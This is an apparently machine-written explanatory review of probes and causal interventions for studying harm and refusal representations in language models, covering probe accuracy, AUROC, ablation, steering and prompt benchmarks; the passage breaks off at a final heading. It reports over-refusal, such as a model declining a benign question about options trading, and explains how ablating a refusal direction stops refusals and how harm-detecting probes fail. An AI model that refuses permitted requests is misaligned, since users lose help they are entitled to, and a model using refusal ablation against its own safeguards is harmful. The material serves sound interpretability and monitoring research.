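# What probes and causal interventions show about safety representations in language models

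## Representations, probes and interventions in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Companies that build chat assistants from these models train them to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Researchers who study safety representations try to find where and how these activations encode the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one.

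Researchers usually start with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to predict a property of the input. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers of this kind to detect harmful requests from the activations of models in three families. Accuracy was above 98% for every pairing of model and dataset when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also work well alongside other classifiers in detecting requests for help with cyber misuse.

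If a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on held-out data, the distinction can be decoded from the model's activations. A high score does not establish that the model causally uses the distinction, which would mean that changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way. It also leaves open whether the probe responds to harm or to alarming words. Researchers test for causal use with interventions, in which they alter the activations while the model runs and record what it then writes.

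### From a prompt to the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, worked with models whose vectors run from 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and the running sum is the residual stream. For the token at position t, layer l performs the update

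h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term brings in information from position t and the positions before it. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) term comes from a small network that works on each position separately. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 640 residual-stream vectors, one per token at each layer, and a researcher has to choose which to examine.

Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at a token cannot depend on later text. The vector at "kill" is therefore identical in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and a probe can tell the two requests apart only from "Python" or "person" onwards.

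A chat model also receives more than the user's words. Software wraps them in a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that mark who is speaking. In simplified form, the input for the Python question looks like this:

| Part of the input, in order | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| a marker that opens the user's turn | template |
| How, can, I, kill, a, Python, process | user's text |
| ? | user's text: the last instruction token |
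| a marker that closes the user's turn | template |
| a marker that opens the assistant's turn | template: the last template token |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two token positions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2: the last instruction token, which ends the user's own text, and the last template token, which ends the whole prompt, just before the reply begins. By the last instruction token, the model has processed the entire request. The template tokens after it differ between models but are the same for every user. They still affect whether the model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

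### Fitting a probe and a direction

To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, records a vector for each one and trains a classifier on most of them, keeping the rest for testing. The details vary. Wang and colleagues take the vector at the last token of the last layer and train a support vector machine. Tsatsos averages the residual stream over the last eight tokens and fits a logistic regression. A linear probe's output is a score,

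score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each of its coordinates, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Training changes w and b only; the model stays as it was. And since the score depends only on the part of h that lies along w, an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without the score changing at all.

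A difference-in-means direction is the mean activation on one class of prompts minus the mean on the other, so it needs no training. Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, and two harmful prompts gave (5, 1) and (3, 3) while two harmless ones gave (1, 0) and (−1, 4). The means are (4, 2) and (0, 2), and their difference is (4, 0). The second coordinate varies widely from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both classes, so its difference is zero. Dividing by the length, 4, gives the direction v = (1, 0).

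Computing such a vector takes few examples. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32 of each.

Scoring each activation with h·v turns the direction into a classifier, but a probe trained by logistic regression on the same data can find a different direction. Logistic regression accounts for how much each coordinate varies, so it may put a large weight on a coordinate whose mean differs only slightly between the classes, provided the difference is reliable.

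### Accuracy, AUROC and the threshold

To classify prompts from a probe's scores, someone must pick a threshold and flag every prompt that scores at or above it. Accuracy is the share of prompts classified correctly, so it depends on both the threshold and the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. For example, on a test set of 99 harmless prompts and one harmful one, a probe that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

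AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. With three harmful and three harmless prompts, AUROC is the fraction of the nine harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. The invented scores below show how much the two measures can differ when the threshold is fixed at 0.

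| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, 2, 1 | −1, −2, −3 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Every score 4 higher | 7, 6, 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Every score 4 lower | −1, −2, −3 | −5, −6, −7 | 1.0 | 50% |

In all three rows, the probe scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Yet in the second row it flags every harmless prompt, and in the third it misses every harmful one. If the test set had contained only harmful prompts, accuracy in the third row would have been 0%, and AUROC would have been undefined because there would have been no harmless prompts to compare them with. Accuracy can therefore collapse on new prompts either because the probe no longer separates harmful from harmless prompts or because the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. A new threshold fixes only the second problem.

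In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18, so someone monitoring only AUROC would have missed the problem.

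### Changing activations instead of reading them

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along one direction. For an activation h and a direction v of length one, the formula is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the dot product h·v is 3×1 + 4×0 = 3, so h′ = (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). This sets the first coordinate to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. The formula requires v to have length 1. With v = (2, 0), it would give (3, 4) − 6(2, 0) = (−9, 4), which flips the sign of the first coordinate and triples its size instead of setting it to 0.

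Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of steering. With α = 2, the activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). With α = −3, it becomes (0, 4), which matches the result of ablation only because this activation's value along v happened to be 3. Ablation also changes (−1, 4) to (0, 4), but steering with α = −3 changes it to (−4, 4). Ablation gives every activation the same value along v, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount and so keeps the differences between prompts.

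A value of α is hard to interpret outside its own experiment. To raise refusal rates, Joad and colleagues chose α = 100 for Gemma 2 9B and α = 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, both with a direction of length one. Arditi and colleagues add the difference-in-means vector at its full length, which is equivalent to using a direction of length one and setting α to the distance between the two class means.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs the component along v, and steering tests whether adding to that component is enough to cause the behaviour. Both tests are imperfect. Ablation sets the component to zero, which isn't necessarily neutral. If the model's activations are normally around 2 along v, ablation moves them outside their usual range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point and reports a model that produced nonsense under ablation. A model that produces nonsense has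 also stopped refusing, so a fall in the refusal rate is informative only if the replies remain coherent.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, for instance from "kill a person" into "kill a Python process", and measures the change in output.

### The prompt sets

What a probe or a direction captures depends on the prompts behind it, and four public sets recur throughout this literature.

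*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes AdvBench as a list of 520 harmful behaviours written as instructions.

Harmless instructions for comparison usually come from *Alpaca*. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written instructions and used one of OpenAI's models to generate 52,000 more, covering everyday tasks such as drafting an email.

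*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a hand-written set of 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, the unsafe contrast to "kill a Python process" is "kill a person". The safe prompts come in ten types, including homonyms, figures of speech ("kill time") and violence in video games.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) did something similar by machine and at a much larger scale. It used a language model to write toxic prompts and then rewrite each into five that sound harmful but are benign. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. The set holds 80,000 such prompts, plus about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models refused and 600 toxic ones for comparison.

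Alpaca prompts are easy negatives when paired with AdvBench's harmful prompts. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as in harm, so a classifier can use any of these differences to separate them. XSTest and OR-Bench supply hard negatives, which are harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. However, some OR-Bench prompts labelled harmless may be harmful. When Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with expert judgement, the vote passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. They estimate that at most about 1.8% of the prompts that pass are toxic, since few were toxic before the vote. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because it keeps only prompts that strong models refuse.

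Scores are also not directly comparable across prompt sets. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On four models, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Here, a model recognises harm if its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests and its later computation uses that difference. Refusal, by contrast, refers to what the model writes. Researchers often detect it by searching the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this doesn't show why the model declined.

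Models sometimes refuse safe requests and comply with harmful ones. In one example that Zhao and colleagues collected, Llama 3 declined to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a strategy for trading financial options. Cui and colleagues call this over-refusal, meaning that the model refuses although a safe and plausible answer exists. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model represented the question as harmful or the word "strangle" triggered a refusal without any such representation.

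Joad and colleagues sort prompts into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, and benign and answered. Most simple experiments use only harmful prompts that are refused and benign prompts that are answered. A chat model refuses nearly everything in AdvBench and answers nearly everything in Alpaca, so "harmful" and "refused" label nearly the same prompts, and a probe or direction fitted to them could track either property. The other two groups take some effort to fill. Zhao and colleagues found almost no AdvBench prompts that their models would answer under the normal template, so they had to look for accepted harmful requests in another benchmark, Sorry-Bench.

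A harmfulness direction is meant to represent whether a request is harmful, and a refusal direction whether the model will refuse it. These are intended meanings, and the names alone don't establish what the directions represent. Arditi and colleagues subtract the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, at template tokens after the instruction. They call the result a refusal direction because they select it for its effect on refusals. Zhao and colleagues perform the same subtraction at the last instruction token and call the result a harmfulness direction. Both papers contrast similar kinds of prompts, so the basis for the different names is the token position and whatever the interventions then show.

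## What probe accuracy can show in principle

It takes three inferences, each of which can fail, to get from a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts to the conclusion that the model represents harm and uses that representation.

1. The probe classifies its training prompts correctly, so it will classify new ones correctly. This fails if the probe has only fitted the particular prompts in its training set.
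2. The probe classifies new prompts correctly, so it reads harm. This fails if something else, such as alarming wording, accompanies harm in both the training and the test prompts.
3. The activations carry information about harm, so the model's replies depend on it. This fails if no later computation uses that part of the activations.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates, H and W. H is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. W is +1 for alarming wording and −1 for ordinary wording. H and W agree on 95% of prompts. One exception is "How can I kill a Python process?", where H = −1 and W = +1. The model refuses whenever W = +1, and H has no effect on its replies.

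A probe that reads H predicts harm correctly on every prompt, and one that reads W does so on 95% of them. In a second test set, H and W are balanced and independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the prompts. The H probe still scores 100% on this set, but the W probe drops to 50%, which is chance.

Ablation reverses the ranking. Removing H turns the Python question from (−1, +1) into (0, +1), and the model still refuses it. Removing W turns the same question into (−1, 0). W is then never +1, so the model no longer refuses any prompt.

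| Coordinate | Accuracy at predicting harm, original prompts | Accuracy, balanced prompts | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100% | 100% | unchanged |
| W | 95% | 50% | none |

The more accurate probe relies on the coordinate that the model doesn't use. Testing on the balanced set can't show this, because it only distinguishes a probe that detects harm from one that detects wording. Finding out which coordinate drives refusal requires an intervention.

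A difference-in-means direction would mix the two coordinates. If half the original prompts are harmful and the mismatches are split evenly, the class means are (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.9), and their difference is (2, 1.8). Ablating that direction moves a harmful, alarming prompt from (1, 1) to about (−0.05, 0.06). If the model refuses only when the second coordinate is above 0.5, it now answers the prompt. A researcher who had called this the harmfulness direction might conclude that the model uses harm to decide whether to refuse, even though the whole effect comes from W. Testing the Python question would reveal the mistake, because ablation moves it only from (−1, 1) to about (−0.94, 1.05) and the model still refuses it.

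### Why unused properties stay decodable

A model can carry H without using it. An activation is computed from the text, and if no two prompts produce the same activation, the activation determines the prompt and every property of it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from such a lossless encoding. A linear probe is far more limited, but each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a property that an early layer writes in linearly readable form tends to stay readable unless later layers cancel or swamp it.

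Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep information that cannot help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one version of each network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. They trained the other version on the same number of pairs of mixed tense. They then trained probes to tell past from present on a separate set, where guessing scores 50%. On one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training.

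Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. Software sorted the sentences by tense, and its labels matched the probing benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake.

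Experiments with artificial strings show that a probe can decode a property from a network whose task gave it no use for that property. The right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect c with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers made the network's vectors smaller, probe accuracy fell but accuracy on the main task held steady. These were small networks, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to linear probes on chat models.

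### More dimensions than prompts

Training accuracy is even weaker evidence, because a linear classifier in d dimensions can fit any assignment of two labels to up to d + 1 points, barring coincidences such as three points on a line. For example, there are eight ways to assign two labels to three points in a plane, and if the points are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the classes every time. There are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square, and a straight line fails only on the two that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

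Real probes are usually well inside this range. Tsatsos used the 450 prompts of XSTest, and one of his models has activations of 3,584 numbers. A linear probe that scores exactly +1 on every prompt labelled harmful and −1 on every other must satisfy 450 equations, one per prompt. It has 3,585 adjustable numbers, consisting of 3,584 weights and the constant b. Unless some activations are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for any set of labels. Even if a researcher labelled the prompts by tossing a coin, a linear classifier could reach 100% accuracy on them.

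A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 extends the count to larger samples. Half of all labellings remain separable when there are twice as many points as adjustable numbers, which here means 7,170 prompts. The large-sample formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives a share close to 100% at 6,500 prompts and close to zero at 8,000.

Perfect training accuracy is common in practice too. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier perfectly separated the training examples in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls, and in one model each activation had 4,096 numbers. Because it reports training accuracy, it also trained "null probes" on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology, to check whether any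 difference in topic would give the same score.

Only held-out accuracy counts, since a probe trained on coin-toss labels will average 50% on new prompts. How the researcher splits the prompts also matters. Tsatsos sorted XSTest into eight groups, keeping each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe contrast, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" therefore always fell on the same side of the split. He also chose the layer using only the training groups, because choosing the layer with the best test score would have favoured lucky results.

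### Control tasks

Even held-out accuracy can reward memorisation if the same words appear in training and testing. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, and with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as

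selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which could account for the probe's slightly higher accuracy there.

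*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.5% on these tags, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although another experiment in the paper suggested otherwise. Activations encode which word is present, so some of the control accuracy may come from the representation rather than the probe.

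Harm is a property of a whole request, but it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to sentences, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. One substitute is to shuffle the training labels but not the test labels, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. For difference-in-means directions, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares results against directions built from random labels and against random directions. It also accounts for how widely each control's scores vary, which matters because a single random direction can score well by luck.

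These controls address memorisation and chance, but not the confusion of harm with wording. In the two-coordinate example, the W probe scores 95% with the true labels and would average 50% over many shuffles, so its selectivity would be 45 points even though it reads wording. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this example shows that the inference is too strong.

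### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the properties that probes can decode from it. The method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions the probe uses, and trains another probe on what is left. It repeats this until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label, then measures how well BERT still predicts words.

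Removing many directions could damage the model regardless of what they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran a random-direction control, removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. The table gives four of their six properties. The model predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
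|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could read where phrases start, yet removing that information did not make word prediction worse. Removing grammatical relations lowered word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowered it almost as much, which shows why the control is necessary. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (about 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship, but the phrase result alone shows that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can read accurately.

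That result holds for one layer and one kind of input. Elazar and colleagues removed the information at BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for the random control. Removing it at some middle layers also had a small effect. The model may have finished using the information before the last layer.

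Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, after which the model did better on sentences that test agreement. By contrast, *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a direction that distinguished new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices. Belinkov concludes that probes can support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted, but that claims about whether a model uses the property need interventions.

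### What probes are good for

A probe can show that information is linearly readable from a model's activations. In the two-coordinate example, the model answers harmful requests that use ordinary wording, even though its activations distinguish them from harmless requests. The H probe's score on the balanced set shows this without any intervention, so a developer can conclude that the fault lies in how the model uses its activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that a false answer doesn't necessarily mean the information was missing, since linear classifiers can separate true from false statements, and do so best in the middle layers of small models such as Llama 3 8B.

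Probes also need little data and compute. Tsatsos notes that they take only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that very few positive examples may be enough when negative ones are plentiful, though one of its tasks was spam detection, which the paper acknowledges is a simple concept for current models. An operator who only wants to flag harmful requests can rely on a probe even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads, as long as the probe stays accurate on new requests. A probe that reads W would not stay accurate.

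Finally, probes can help researchers choose where to intervene. Even a short prompt yields hundreds of residual-stream vectors, and testing an intervention at each one takes far more computation than fitting a probe there. In amnesic probing, the probes also supply the directions to remove. But a property may not matter most in the layers where probes read it best. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing part-of-speech information damaged predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so a search limited to the layers with the highest probe accuracy would have missed layer 3.

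### What a failed probe means

A model could be using information even if a linear probe for it does no better than chance, because later layers can perform non-linear computations. Elazar and colleagues' argument that chance accuracy rules out use therefore doesn't hold for linear probes. In the two-coordinate example, let the property be whether H and W disagree. On the balanced set, the mean activation is (0, 0) both when they agree and when they disagree, so the difference-in-means direction is zero. No linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right, but an MLP in a later layer could compute the product H×W, which gives the answer every time.

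Amnesic probing offers some evidence that this matters in real models. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers must have recovered the information, perhaps from a non-linear form that survived the removal or from BERT's special tokens, which the procedure left untouched.

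A probe can also fail for lack of training data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which used activations with 5,376 dimensions, the score on one control test rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852. A researcher with only the smaller set could easily have concluded that the activations lacked the information.

Probe accuracy also depends on the choice of token and layer. A probe that reads a token before "Python" or "person" lacks the information it needs to tell the two cases apart. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes truth becoming harder to decode in a model's later layers. The information may be gone from those layers, or it may still be there but no longer linearly separable, and a linear probe would score low either way.

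A failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier, with this much data, could not predict the property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from the activations at this token and layer. To check whether the probe had too little data, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the same number of prompts to predict something the activations are known to contain, such as the topic. If that probe succeeds, a general lack of data becomes a less likely explanation for the failure. A non-linear probe, compared with one trained on shuffled labels, can then test whether the information is present in a form a linear probe cannot use.

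## Do harm probes detect harm or its wording?

Wang and colleagues altered their test prompts in several ways to find out what their near-perfect probes had learned. They concluded that the probes had picked up phrasing and trigger words rather than harm. The experiments are strong evidence against those particular probes, but weaker evidence about harm probes in general, and weaker still about what the underlying models represent.

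### New datasets and new wording

The first test changed the dataset between training and testing. Each probe was trained to separate Alpaca's everyday instructions from one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. It was then tested on three other sets: Dolly, which contains harmless instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful ones. The table gives the range of accuracies across seven chat models.

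| Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

In nine of the 14 pairings of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful prompts. In the most extreme case, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flagged 10.2% of Dolly's instructions and none of HarmBench's prompts.

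Next they compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which has no access to activations. It counts how often each word or short run of words (an n-gram) appears in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then classifies a new prompt by combining these frequencies as if the n-grams were independent. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so words alone are nearly enough to tell these datasets apart. That makes the original 98% unimpressive, but it doesn't prove that the probes relied on words, since two classifiers can give the same answers using different features.

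To separate harm from phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in four datasets of harmful prompts with harmless ones, while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the share classified as harmless rose to between 83% and 100%.

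Phrasing clearly had a large effect, but it is harder to tell how much the content mattered because one combination of phrasing and content is missing. The figures below are for AdvBench and HarmBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | nearly all flagged | not tested |
| Harmless | 64–79% flagged | 0–17% flagged |

If the probes had still flagged harmful prompts after a paraphrase, they would have been responding to content as well as phrasing; otherwise, phrasing would explain almost everything. The left-hand column already suggests that content had some effect, since the probes failed to flag between a fifth and a third of the prompts when the harmful words were replaced.

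The instructions for GPT-4o's rewrites included "lauder clothes", which is not normal English, as a replacement for "launder money". They also required GPT-4o to preserve the original meaning as well as the structure. Some rewrites may therefore have produced unusual activations, and others may have stayed harmful.

In the last test, the probes flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which share their vocabulary with unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a single alarming word can trigger a probe even when the prompt isn't phrased like those in a harmful dataset.

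### Lost separation or a shifted threshold

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on it is the share of prompts that score above the threshold. Low accuracy could therefore mean that the scores shifted, even if the probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The published figures narrow this down a little. Let t be the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags and f the share of harmless ones. If we draw one prompt of each kind at random, then with probability t(1 − f) the harmful one is above the threshold and the harmless one is not, so the ranking is right. With probability (1 − t)f it is the other way round, and the ranking is wrong. The threshold says nothing about the remaining pairs. So

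t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − t)f

For the Llama 3.1 8B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval, t was 0.29 on HarmBench and f was 0.14 on Dolly, so AUROC could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.90. The upper limit is 0.90 even for the Gemma probe that caught nothing. These probes certainly no longer ranked examples almost perfectly, but their accuracies could come from either a useful ranking or a worthless one.

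Studies that report AUROC also find that probes separate harmful from harmless prompts less well on new datasets, but the drop is much smaller than the accuracies suggest. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites an earlier study by Fomin that trained classifiers on all but one of a collection of datasets and tested them on the one left out. AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower than when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. In David and Fomin's own experiments on 13 datasets, an ordinary linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench when HarmBench was left out of training. These probes were trained on a much wider mix of prompts than Wang and colleagues' were, so the choice of metric may not fully explain the smaller drop.

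### A probe learns what its training data rewards

When the harmless prompts are easy to tell from the harmful ones, as Alpaca's are, a classifier can do almost as well by detecting the topic, phrasing or punctuation that accompanies harm as by detecting harm itself. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

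Wang and colleagues read their probes at the last token, where a probe could easily pick up a cue such as final punctuation. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" would leave that cue intact. Punctuation can't be the whole explanation, though, because HarmBench prompts don't end with any, and the probes misclassified the rewritten versions of those prompts too.

Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with other classifiers, with base models and with activations from the first, middle and last layers. The probes still failed, and the researchers concluded that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. But the training data contained the same superficial patterns every time, so any classifier that learned the easiest way to separate the examples would have failed in the same way. Showing that the method is at fault would require removing those patterns from the training data and finding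 that the probes still failed.

A badly trained probe also does not show that the model has no representation of harm. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, and Wang and colleagues accept that the probes are at fault. But these were again the easy datasets, so the models could have scored highly just by recognising sensitive topics.

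To make use of a model's ability to classify when asked, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to begin its reply with a class label. They then read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the Llama 3.1 8B probe's AUROC on the held-out HarmBench dataset from 0.81 to 0.91. Averaged over nine datasets, the gain was 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma 4, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5, where the probe was already close to its ceiling.

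The labels "A" and "B", with no explanation of what they stood for, worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". An instruction only to read the message carefully did not help on Llama. David and Fomin therefore attribute the improvement to the request to classify, and do not claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness. The result does show that how well a probe generalises depends on what the model has been asked to do, as well as on the model and the classifier.

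### Probes compared with the text alone

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is a more direct test. If the probe beats a good text-only classifier on prompts whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are harmful, the activations must contain information that the classifier missed. Tsatsos ran this comparison on XSTest, training both on the same prompts and testing them on types of prompt that neither had seen.

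| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.508 |
| Single words | 0.679 |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.680 |
| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 |
| Probes on four base models | 0.878–0.931 |

On average, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, and they beat it in all eight held-out groups for all four models. This would be hard to explain if harm probes only detected keywords. But a classifier of character sequences can't combine "kill" with "process" as a language model can, so some of the margin may come from ordinary language understanding rather than a representation of harm.

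Tsatsos then tested the same classifiers on OR-Bench, comparing 655 toxic prompts with 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's to 0.640. The probe beat the text classifier by 0.20 on the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, but by only 0.03 on Llama 3.1 8B, where the confidence intervals overlapped. When he replaced the harmless OR-Bench prompts with Alpaca instructions, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998, so testing only on Alpaca would have hidden the probes' weakness on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

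The results are similar at the default threshold, where the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, 0% to 3% of Alpaca instructions and 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Labelling errors in OR-Bench may inflate that last figure, but they would have to be very common to explain a third of the set. The probes respond to harm to some extent, but also to the appearance of harm.

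An exploratory check suggests the same thing. Tsatsos passed the difference-in-means direction for Qwen2.5-14B through the model's output layer to find the words most associated with it. The words at the unsafe end included "rape" but also "contraception", which is sensitive but not harmful. In two of the four models, the list was mostly meaningless fragments, and his conclusions do not rely on this check.

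### Hard negatives that turn out to be easy

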